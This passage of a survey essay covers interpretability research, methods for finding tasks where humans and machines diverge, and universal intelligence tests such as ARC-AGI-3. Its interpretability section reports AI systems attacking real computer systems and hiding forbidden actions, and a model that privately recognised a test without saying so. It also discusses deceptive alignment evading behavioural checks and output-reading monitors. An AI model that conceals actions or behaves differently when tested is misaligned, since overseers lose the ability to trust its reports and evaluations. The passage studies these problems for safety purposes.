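| State | Switches | Translation into "at least one, but not both" | Translation into "left alone or right alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both off | None on | Neither case |
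| 2 | Left on | At least one, not both | Left alone |
| 3 | Right on | At least one, not both | Right alone |
| 4 | Both on | At least one, and both | Neither case |

Replacing state 2 with state 4 changes the answer from yes to no, as both methods predict, so the dictionaries remain correct even after an intervention. But the first layer has only recorded its input, and all the logic is in the dictionary. For a language model, the dictionary would be another large network, which could do most of the task itself. Sutter and others found mappings that perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights. Those models could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

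Probing researchers had faced the same problem years earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. The remedies used for probes also help here. Researchers can allow only simple mappings, such as weighted sums, and distrust any method that also finds the algorithm in a random network.

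Restricting the mapping means guessing how networks store information. If a network stores something in a more complicated way, weighted sums will miss it. Sutter and others conclude that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

These doubts apply to some internal findings more than others. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the modular addition network's units with formulas, and those formulas are much stronger evidence than a successful patch or a flexible mapping could provide.

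### What interpretability teams do now

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how those components interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that this has proved difficult, and that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Neel Nanda and others) describes it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving practical problems directly.

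Lindsey's reasons concern both the models and the difficulty of the research. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading what it writes may miss more than they used to. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

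Translating activations into ordinary language has proved easier than explaining whole mechanisms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first describes a set of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. The researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

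The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and a pair of language models is a very powerful mapping. Sutter's result is a reason to be careful with such a tool, which is presumably why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

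Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding networks directly. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that single units are much easier to interpret than the field had believed. The researchers who first studied an early image classifier could make sense of almost none of the units in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap offer partial support from language models. Single units usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

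If Cammarata is right, researchers will find it easier to identify what a network contains, but they will still have to decide whether it counts as understanding. For example, most of the units important to Llama3-8B's arithmetic were easy to interpret, and together they formed a bag of heuristics.

### Behaviour, structure or both?

Since mechanisms are hard to identify, perhaps examiners should rely on behaviour alone, as long as they test it in enough varied situations. They can observe a model's answers directly but have to infer its mechanism. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers often infer what a component does by changing it and watching how the model's behaviour changes, so much of the internal evidence is itself behavioural. A wide enough test would also expose the gaps in a bag of heuristics without any need to examine the model's internal units. If a flaw made no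 difference in any situation, it is hard to see why it would matter.

This argument assumes that behaviour in the tests resembles behaviour elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, and adding more tests won't help if it recognises those too. Barez and colleagues warn that the usual behavioural safety measures aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The finding about Claude Opus 4.6 shows that written output can't be relied on to reveal when a model has recognised a test, though it doesn't show that the model would have acted differently in real use. Developers can also observe behaviour in real use, but they have to decide whether to release a model before they can observe it there.

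People who think structure is decisive have a good explanation of why behaviour isn't enough to show understanding. Block's lookup machine and the two skull networks show that systems can give the same outputs for quite different reasons. Knowing a mechanism also lets us predict cases nobody has tried. For example, someone who knows the formula for the dials can predict the network's answer to a sum without running it.

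However, deciding which structures count brings us back to behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf prefer a general algorithm to a lookup table because the algorithm can deal with new problems, which is a claim about what the system would do. A defender of structure could say that a unified mechanism matters for its own sake. On the dependence account, for instance, a system that gets every answer right by using unconnected rules still fails to grasp how the facts depend on one another. Someone who holds the ability account would ask what such a system is missing, and no experiment will settle that disagreement.

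Researchers can use behavioural and internal evidence to correct each other before they settle which internal structures would count as understanding. Millière and Rathkopf describe a cycle in which discoveries about mechanisms change researchers' idea of an ability, and the new idea guides the next search for mechanisms. Williams and colleagues want behavioural tests to do more than count right answers, because errors in unusual cases can indicate which algorithm a system uses.

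Researchers can validate internal findings on models whose flaws they already know, which avoids judging those findings by behaviour that may itself be misleading. Doctors similarly validate a blood test on patients whose diagnosis they know before using it on anyone else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that its makers had deliberately misaligned, and the agents with access to the translated activations did better than those without it. The weakness of this approach is that a planted flaw may look different inside a model from one that arose by accident.

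When behavioural and internal evidence conflict, researchers can often design an experiment to find out which is misleading. If a model does well on an arithmetic exam but seems to use a bag of heuristics, they can test whether it fails on the sums where its units give the right answer the least support. This prediction would be rough, because Nikankin and colleagues found only a slight difference in support between right and wrong answers. If researchers suspect that a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, they can suppress its internal representation of being tested and rerun the test. If the model then behaves worse, and suppressing unrelated representations has no such effect, its original result is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use.

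## How can tasks be found on which humans and machines diverge?

To find out whether a model's right answers come from a bag of heuristics, an examiner needs sums on which the heuristics fail, and an ordinary arithmetic exam may contain very few. Divergences between people and machines, meaning systematic differences in which items they get right, how they err, or how they respond, are hard to find for the same reason. A good model and a competent person both answer most exam questions correctly, so most questions can't be used to tell them apart.

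Researchers have four main ways to search for tasks on which humans and machines diverge. They can predict a system's errors from its training, construct inputs by optimisation, let another model propose tasks, or give people and machines the same items and compare their answers to each one.

### Predicting errors from training

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked what mistakes training to predict internet text should cause a language model to make on tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. Biologists reason about animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, while scrub jays depend much less on buried seeds. We would therefore expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and experiments confirm that they do.

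McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, which here says that

P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a coded message reads "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" A perfect decoder can rule out every other sentence from the code alone, so the oddness of this one makes no difference. An imperfect decoder also gives some weight to "own". If the letters favour "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times more probable at the end of that sentence, the decoder will favour "own" by 50 to 1.

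To test this, the researchers used rot-13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" They encoded three sets of sentences for GPT-4 to decode. The first set came from a news site. For the second, they replaced some of the words with improbable ones, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

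They also expected models to do better on tasks that are common in their training text. The same method works for any shift from 1 to 25, but people write about some shifts much more than others. Explanations of the code often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

| Shift | News sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
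| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 50% or more |
| All others | Less than 3% |

A person who could undo shifts of 1 and 3 would presumably manage 2 as well.

The sorting results are better evidence that frequency was the cause. Internet text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%, so it had no general trouble sorting backwards.

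A standard test of rot-13 would probably have missed the effect of probability, because its designer would take sentences from ordinary text, which by definition contains few improbable ones.

However, McCoy and colleagues didn't give these tasks to people. They point out that people also correct odd sentences without noticing, for example by reading "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the daughter received the candle. They expect the effects to be smaller in people, which seems likely. But until someone tests people on the same tasks, the method has shown that a machine makes predictable errors and only probably diverges from humans.

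A year later, the same researchers tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Whether a task was common or rare mattered much less. The model scored 100% when it had to form a word from the first letters of a list of words, and 99.9% when it had to use the second letters. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters, so they were evidently still harder for it. A gap in accuracy also reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i".

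o1 is an old model now, and these results don't show how much of the effect remains in current ones. A related pattern did appear in 2026, though. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares models' answers to riddles that have a trick with their answers to questions that have none.

| Model | Right when there is a trick | Right when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
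| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |

Someone who thought about the training text could have predicted this, because almost everything on the internet worded like a riddle has a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score suggests that models trained on such text don't have to make this error.

### Constructing inputs by optimisation

If researchers can't predict where a network will go wrong, they may be able to compute an input that exposes it. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, did this for networks that recognise handwritten digits:

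1. Choose two networks, A and B, and two digits, such as 7 and 3.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Give the image a score, which is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability that it contains a 7, one minus A's probability of a 3, B's probability of a 3, and one minus B's probability of a 7.
4. Change the pixels slightly in whatever direction raises the score, and repeat until it stops rising.
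5. Keep the image if its score is at least 0.75.
6. Ask people how likely it is that the image contains each digit.

Suppose A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7. The score is the smallest of the four numbers 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, so the image scores 0.80 and qualifies. The score is high only when both networks are confident and contradict each other.

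If network A classifies an image as a 7 and network B classifies it as a 3, people's answers will show that at least one network is wrong, and that both are if people see neither digit. The researchers don't need to know the right answer when they construct the image, whereas someone who makes an adversarial example usually has to assume that the changes don't alter the true label.

Golan and colleagues made 720 of these images with nine networks and showed them to 30 people, along with 100 ordinary digits. Most of the networks had learned only to tell the digits apart. When two of these disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, so neither network had predicted their judgements well. The network that best predicted people's judgements had learned what images of each digit look like. On the ordinary digits alone, however, some of the networks that did badly overall did better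 than this one. A second experiment used small photographs of animals and vehicles, with 60 people and seven networks, and the best network was again one that had partly learned what such images look like. In both experiments, other people's answers predicted a person's judgements better than any network did.

Images that people and a network classify differently are evidence against the network as an account of human vision. With digits, the network is also wrong when it disagrees with people, because a 7 is whatever people read as a 7. But a network that disagrees with every eye doctor about a patient's sex, judging from a photograph of the retina, may be right.

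A later experiment shows how much the choice of inputs matters. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), Golan, Guo and colleagues trained six networks with the same design on different tasks, such as identifying faces or recognising objects. People arranged pairs of computer-generated faces by how different they looked, and the researchers checked which network's internal representations best predicted the order. They tried three sets of faces, each with 30 people. With random faces, no network was significantly better than all the rest. The same was true of faces chosen to cover an even range of differences, although people agreed closely about them and every network predicted their answers well. When the researchers optimised the faces to make the networks disagree, one network's predictions were clearly the best. That network had learned to work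 out the settings of the program that drew the training faces, which may have helped it because the same program drew the test faces.

An examiner who used only the evenly spaced faces would have concluded that all six networks judge faces much as people do. But a low score on the optimised set doesn't show that a network is generally unlike people, because the researchers chose those faces to magnify differences. They recommend using such scores to compare networks, not as an absolute measure.

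In 2023 Jenelle Feather and others used optimisation to look for inputs that a network treats as equivalent and people don't. They called these inputs model metamers, after the metamers of colour vision, which are physically different lights that look the same colour. They recorded a network's activations in one layer for a natural image or sound, then adjusted noise until it produced almost the same activations. The later layers work only from those activations, so the network gives both inputs the same label.

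People could usually recognise metamers that matched the original in an early layer of the network, but many that matched it in a late layer looked or sounded like noise to them. Metamers show that a network can ignore almost everything people rely on, while adversarial examples may work through image features that people don't notice.

However, other networks also often failed to recognise a network's metamers, so the divergence is partly between that one network and both people and other networks. Researchers have to test several machines to find out whether a difference is really between people and machines.

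### Letting a model propose the tasks

People have to think of a prediction to test or a pair of labels to contrast, so both methods depend on what occurs to them. In 2025 Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune handed this part of the work to a language model. In their procedure, Automated Capability Discovery, a model called the scientist invents tasks for another called the subject, which can be a second copy of the same model:

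1. The scientist receives a sample of the tasks tried so far, with the results.
2. It writes a new task, including the instructions and a way to mark the answers.
3. The system discards the task if it is too similar to an earlier one.
4. The subject attempts the task several times, and the system marks its answers.
5. The task and the results join the collection, and the cycle starts again.

Lu and his colleagues ran this method on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of tasks, which they grouped into dozens of areas of strength and weakness. The people they asked to check the automatic marking mostly agreed with it.

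In one sense, a model can easily think of tasks it can't solve itself, because posing a problem may take much less ability than solving it. For example, it can write a short program that multiplies two large primes, show the model being tested only the product, and ask for the primes. Both models may be unable to find them, but the program can check any answer.

It is harder to think of a kind of task that nobody has described. The AI scientist learned about tasks from human writing, so it will probably tend to suggest tasks people already test. Before 2017, a model that had read every textbook on the eye would have had little reason to suggest trying to tell men's retinas from women's.

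Models may also be poor judges of their own weaknesses. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 10, the difficulty of fifteen cipher, counting and word-order questions it had just answered wrongly. It rated every question 1, and in one case explained that counting characters is straightforward for a computer program. It seems to have based its ratings on what is easy for computers in general. Automated Capability Discovery doesn't rely on such ratings, because the subject model has to attempt every task. But a scientist model that treats counting as trivial may never propose counting a list of 29 letters, a task where GPT-4 often answered 30.

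The procedure also maps only what one model can and can't do, without testing people. The model's failure on a task is a divergence only if people succeed at it. A researcher would have to give people a sample of the tasks, including some the model passed, since people may fail those.

### Comparing answers one by one

Two solvers can get the same score by failing on different items, just as they can get the same score through different processes. Researchers often measure how far the failures coincide with a statistic called error consistency:

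error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two solvers agree on an item, in this sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose that a person and a model each get 80% right. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 76% of the items, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. On a test of 100 items, each solver makes 20 errors, and the possible results include these:

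| Items both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

An error consistency of 0.25 therefore means that they share eight errors where chance would give four.

Error consistency is harder to interpret when one solver is much more accurate than the other. If a model gets 98% of items right and a person gets 90%, they can agree on at most 92%, which happens when the person also fails every item the model fails. The agreement expected by chance is 88.4%, so error consistency can't exceed (0.92 − 0.884) ÷ (1 − 0.884), or about 0.31. A low value may reflect the difference in accuracy more than any difference in what the two find hard.

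Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied error consistency to distorted photographs of objects. They graded every distortion by how much it lowered people's accuracy, because there is no obvious way to equate an amount of blur with a loss of contrast. The grades fell into four bands, from images about as easy as undistorted ones to images on which people were only guessing. In the hardest band, different people's errors had little in common, so a model could hardly be expected to match them.

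In the two middle bands, people generally agreed more with one another than with any model about which images were hard. But under mild distortion, when a person and a model both got an image wrong, several models chose the same wrong label almost as often as a second person did. Models trained on images together with text resembled people most consistently. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about how two other types of network compare.

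### When several answers are right

When a problem has several right answers, humans and machines may choose different ones, but marking answers only as right or wrong hides this. To look for such differences, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) wrote 270 puzzles with three to eight solutions each for *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. In some, the solver had to find one legal move in a sudoku, and in others, a shortest path through a maze or a way to make 24 from four numbers. They gave the puzzles to 521 people, and a hundred times each to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

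They measured the variety of the correct answers with normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) ÷ ln n

Here n is the number of solutions, and p₁ to pₙ are each solution's share of the correct answers. H is 1 if all solutions are equally popular and 0 if everyone gives the same one. With four solutions and shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, H is about 0.12.

| | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
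|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 100 puzzles | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Sudoku only | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

GPT gave practically the same answer to each sudoku every time. Telling the models to answer as a person would, or letting them reason more, didn't consistently bring their choices closer to people's.

Part of this gap may come from comparing a crowd with an individual, a problem that also arose when GPT-4 took a personality questionnaire a hundred times. One person who solved the same sudoku a hundred times might well settle on a favourite move. But the three models resembled one another more than they resembled people, so adding a few more models might not produce the variety of a human crowd.

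People and models also responded differently to small changes in the puzzles. When Wang and colleagues highlighted some squares or reflected the board, the models' choices shifted considerably, although the set of solutions stayed the same. People's choices shifted less when squares were highlighted. But when a puzzle was similar to the one they had just solved, people were more likely than the models to give a matching answer.

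### What people and models find hard

Wang and colleagues also compared difficulty, measured by the time people took and the number of reasoning tokens models used. Within each type of puzzle, people and models tended to find the same ones hard, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 main puzzles, however, the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. People took longest over the arithmetic, where every model used the fewest tokens. The models used the most tokens on the mazes, which people solved faster than average.

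A much larger set of tasks shows a similar reversal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects simple questions that people can answer but models sometimes can't, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People correctly answered 76% of the candidate questions about mathematics and following rules, and 84% of those about images. The 18 models averaged 98% and 83% respectively on the questions kept for the final test. Across 19 finer categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest for people and the hardest for models.

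The people and the models answered different sets of questions here, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The people also had no calculators, search engines or copy and paste, and some of their errors were slips such as leaving out a letter. Still, two studies with different tasks and different measures of difficulty both found the order partly reversed, so either result is less likely to be due to the particular questions used.

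Divergence in difficulty could be useful if people can catch what models miss. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions from nine existing sources, covering general knowledge, long documents and deception detection. With one source excluded because it was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the questions right, and the majority answer of the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

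If the errors were unrelated, that share would be about 0.499 × 0.311, or 15.5%. Assuming that all three figures describe the same questions, people and the model agreed on 63.2% of them, which gives an error consistency of about 0.26. People therefore tended to get the same questions wrong as the model. Some of this overlap arises because a few of the sources, such as the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, were very hard for both.

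Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the model could have reached 77.8% by taking the people's answer on that 8.9%. When the researchers chose between the two answers by how confident each side was, they reached 69.3%, barely more than the model alone. The model was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The people were recruits from an online panel, not specialists, and GPT-5-mini is a small model by current standards, so the 8.9% could be quite different for experts or for a stronger model.

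### How the choice of items decides who wins

A search that keeps only the questions a model gets wrong will produce a test on which people look better, because the model starts with a score of zero. Keeping only the questions people get wrong will make the model look better, even if both tests come from the same collection of questions.

For example, a model might always fail the same 50 of 1,000 questions and get the rest right. A researcher makes a test from those 50 and a random 50 of the other 950. People get 45 of the first group right and 47 of the second, so they score 92% and the model scores 50%. But each question in the second group represents 19 of the original questions (950 ÷ 50). With that weighting, people's estimated score on all 1,000 is (45 + 47 × 19) ÷ 1,000, or 93.8%, and the model's is 95%, so people go from 42 points ahead to 1.2 points behind.

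Kelly and colleagues selected questions in two ways that favoured people. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they dropped it if fewer than three out of four people solved it. The human score rose from 80.3% on the 315 candidate questions to 90.8% on the 136 that passed these filters and a check for ambiguity. They then added three variants of each question, chosen from versions that at least one model had also failed.

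Even so, 12 of the 18 models they tested scored above 90.8% on single attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%. Sixteen of the 18 appeared after the researchers finished collecting questions. The selection favoured people over the models on the panel, but much of that advantage evidently disappeared with newer models.

Kelly and colleagues put more weight on reliability. They estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The estimates were 92.4% of questions for GPT-6.2 Astra and 63.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody gave people the same test, but someone who answered correctly 90.8% of the time and made errors at random would get 16 in a row only about 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21). People would probably do better than that, since those who understand a question should usually be able to answer its variants, but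 it is far from clear that they would beat the best models. The models' lapses matter to anyone who wants to rely on them, but they aren't yet evidence that models diverge from people.

People also saw only the original questions. In one group of four, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 failed attempts. The models may share a blind spot, or the variant may confuse people too.

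### What a fair search would look like

Biased searches can still be useful despite these problems. A single image that two networks confidently label differently, and that people clearly recognise, is enough to show that at least one of the networks diverges from people, however rare such images are. The sampling matters when researchers want to say how large a divergence is, or whether people or machines are better at something.

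For those claims, a fair search would go roughly like this:

1. Define the range of tasks before seeing anyone's answers, for example by listing types of task, levels of difficulty and formats, and draw candidates at random from every combination.
2. Give all the candidates to people and machines, with equivalent instructions, practice and tools.
3. If there are too many to test in full, look for human failures as hard as for machine failures.
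4. Record how many candidates the search rejected and how likely each was to be chosen, so that the results can be weighted.
5. Measure the divergence again with fresh attempts, new variants, and people and models that played no part in the search.

The last step guards against mistaking bad luck for a weakness. If a model fails at random on 10% of its attempts, its collected failures will look like blind spots, but it will get about 90% of them right on a second try. In Humanity's First Exam, about half of the average shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model failed every time, which look like lasting blind spots, and the other half came from questions that it failed only sometimes.

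*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) also proposes checking whether a divergence persists across different prompts, roles and goals. If it persists, it probably comes from how the system represents things, whereas if it changes, it probably comes from how people are using the system. The paper doesn't test this rule. By that rule, the models' narrow choice of puzzle solutions seems more likely to come from how they represent things, since neither a human persona nor more reasoning reliably widened it, though the puzzle study covered only one persona and two levels of reasoning.

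Somebody still has to choose the range of tasks in the first step, and no range is neutral. A random sample of user requests is right for estimating how often a model will fail its users. But it would contain hardly any shuffled sentences in rot-13, so it would miss the clearest evidence that GPT-4's decoding depended on how probable the message was. A sample from all possible strings of letters would be almost entirely gibberish that neither people nor models could do anything with.

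## Can ability be measured on scales that fit any kind of system?

If every selection of tasks favours somebody, one solution is to include every possible task. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a score based on every task that a computer could generate, with more weight on the simpler ones. The score is defined without reference to people, so in principle it could place a chess program, a crow and a schoolteacher on one scale.

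### Rewards in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and took their common core to be an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins if it is right. "One" is the best guess for fair coins, but an agent that can learn will change its guess if the coins are biased. The agent learns the goal from the rewards, as a dog learns from treats, so nobody has to explain it in words.

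The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (upsilon), is

Υ(π) = the sum, over every μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by how likely it is to take each action after any history |
| μ | One environment |
| E | Every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in μ |
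| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because they see a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits them and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason to define intelligence this way. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out an awkward effect of the weighting. Almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, but the few that don't decide almost the entire score.

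The formula gives sensible results in some cases. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards and repeats them would score higher. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

Nobody can calculate the score, partly because there are infinitely many environments. The score also depends on the shortest program for each environment, and confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those never finish running, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition rather than a test. They suggest estimating the score from a random sample of environments.

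The choice of reference machine causes more trouble, because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in environment X and 0.2 in environment Y, while agent B earns 0.2 in X and 0.9 in Y. One machine can describe X more briefly than Y, and another can do the reverse.

| | Program for X | Program for Y | A's score from X and Y | B's score from X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 bits | 13 bits | 0.00090 | 0.00031 |
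| Machine 2 | 13 bits | 10 bits | 0.00031 | 0.00090 |

Any of these machines can imitate any other using a translating program, so switching machines changes K by a limited amount. Legg and Hutter expected the effect on scores to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be as large as possible unless the choice of machine is restricted. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on a given reference machine. Suppose AIXI first presses button 1. In one possible environment, pressing that button ends all reward forever, while pressing any other brings the maximum reward. On a different machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to zero. On another, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.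 Leike and Hutter considered such machines unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

They also showed that a long enough lookup table of AIXI's first moves would score almost as well as AIXI. Anyone persuaded by Block's argument will find this a serious objection, but Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

### Attempts at a practical test

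The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked since the 1990s on turning ideas like these into tests that people, animals and machines could all take, a project he and others later named universal psychometrics. In his first attempt, the C-test, test-takers give the next letter in a sequence. After "a, d, g, j" the answer is "m", and after "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" it is "g", because the letters alternate between two sequences. He rated each sequence by a variant of K that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This makes the rating computable, because a program that runs for ever is never the best description.

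People did worse on the sequences with higher ratings, which is encouraging because the ratings were calculated without any data about people. But a specialised program can do well when the type of question is fixed. Legg and Hutter make the same objection to giving machines IQ tests, since a collection of algorithms for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies might get a respectable score and be nearly useless for anything else.

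In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test that would come closer to measuring universal intelligence. It would draw environments at random, make them more complicated when the agent did well, and give a better estimate the longer it ran. A year later, Hernández-Orallo's group tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error algorithm, and the two got similar scores. Since Q-learning couldn't have held a conversation or found its way across a town, the test must have missed most of what makes people intelligent. Simple, randomly generated environments probably give an agent few chances to use language, plan far ahead or deal with other minds.

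### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill alone is a poor measure, because developers can buy skill with training data or built-in knowledge. If one student reaches a certain chess rating after 100 games and another needs 100,000, their ratings are equal but the first learned far more efficiently. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified a great deal, his formula for a system that reaches a given level of skill is

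intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Difficulty here means how far the task differs from anything the system has practised. Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the information it received while learning. Chollet measured all three by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate this score exactly either. He also thought that intelligence always concerns a particular range of tasks, and that a human frame of reference was necessary.

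His puzzle collection, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a practical substitute. It uses coloured grids in the same format as the ConceptARC puzzles, where models sometimes found unintended rules. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits how much relevant experience a test-taker can have. To equalise priors, the puzzles rely on "core knowledge", the basic ideas about objects and space that psychologists attribute even to infants. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was released in 2025, and its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first.

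*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, introduced a third version made of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a few controls, but receives no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and the score for completing one is

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

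Here "human actions" is the typical number of actions taken by people who completed the level. A player who takes twice as many scores 25%, and one who takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people do.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. The squaring exaggerates this failure only slightly. The testers stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as a human, so a completed level earned at least about 4%. A model scoring 0.50% could therefore have completed at most about an eighth of the levels by weight. By November, the results published by ARC Prize were very different.

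| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

A model's score depends heavily on how testers connect it to the games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. The second arrangement seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. With that arrangement and its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.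 ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

### How much of ARC is still human?

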